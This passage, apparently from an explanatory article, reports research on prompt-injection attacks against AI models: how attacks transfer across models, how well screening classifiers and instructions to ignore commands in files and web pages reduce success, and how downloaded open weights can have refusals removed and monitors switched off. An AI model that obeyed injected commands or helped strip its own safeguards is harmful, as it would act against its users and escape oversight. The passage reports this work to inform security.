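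Models also share flaws more than people do. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model is in a worse position than one with thousands of employees, because the copies are likely to fall for the same message and may all read it at once.

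Developers have advantages too. What one copy of a model learns in training reaches all the others at the next update, while each employee has to learn about phishing separately. Developers can also put checks around a model, much as companies back up their staff with security keys.

Some defenses work much better than others. Nguyen and colleagues tested several against attacks that succeeded 58 percent of the time. Two separate models that screened text for danger, both designed for ordinary chat, reduced this only to about 44 percent. Instructions not to obey commands found in files and web pages reduced it to 14 percent, although one model given these instructions completed fewer of its tasks.

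Safeguards help little once a developer has published a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any outside monitor, and that the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.
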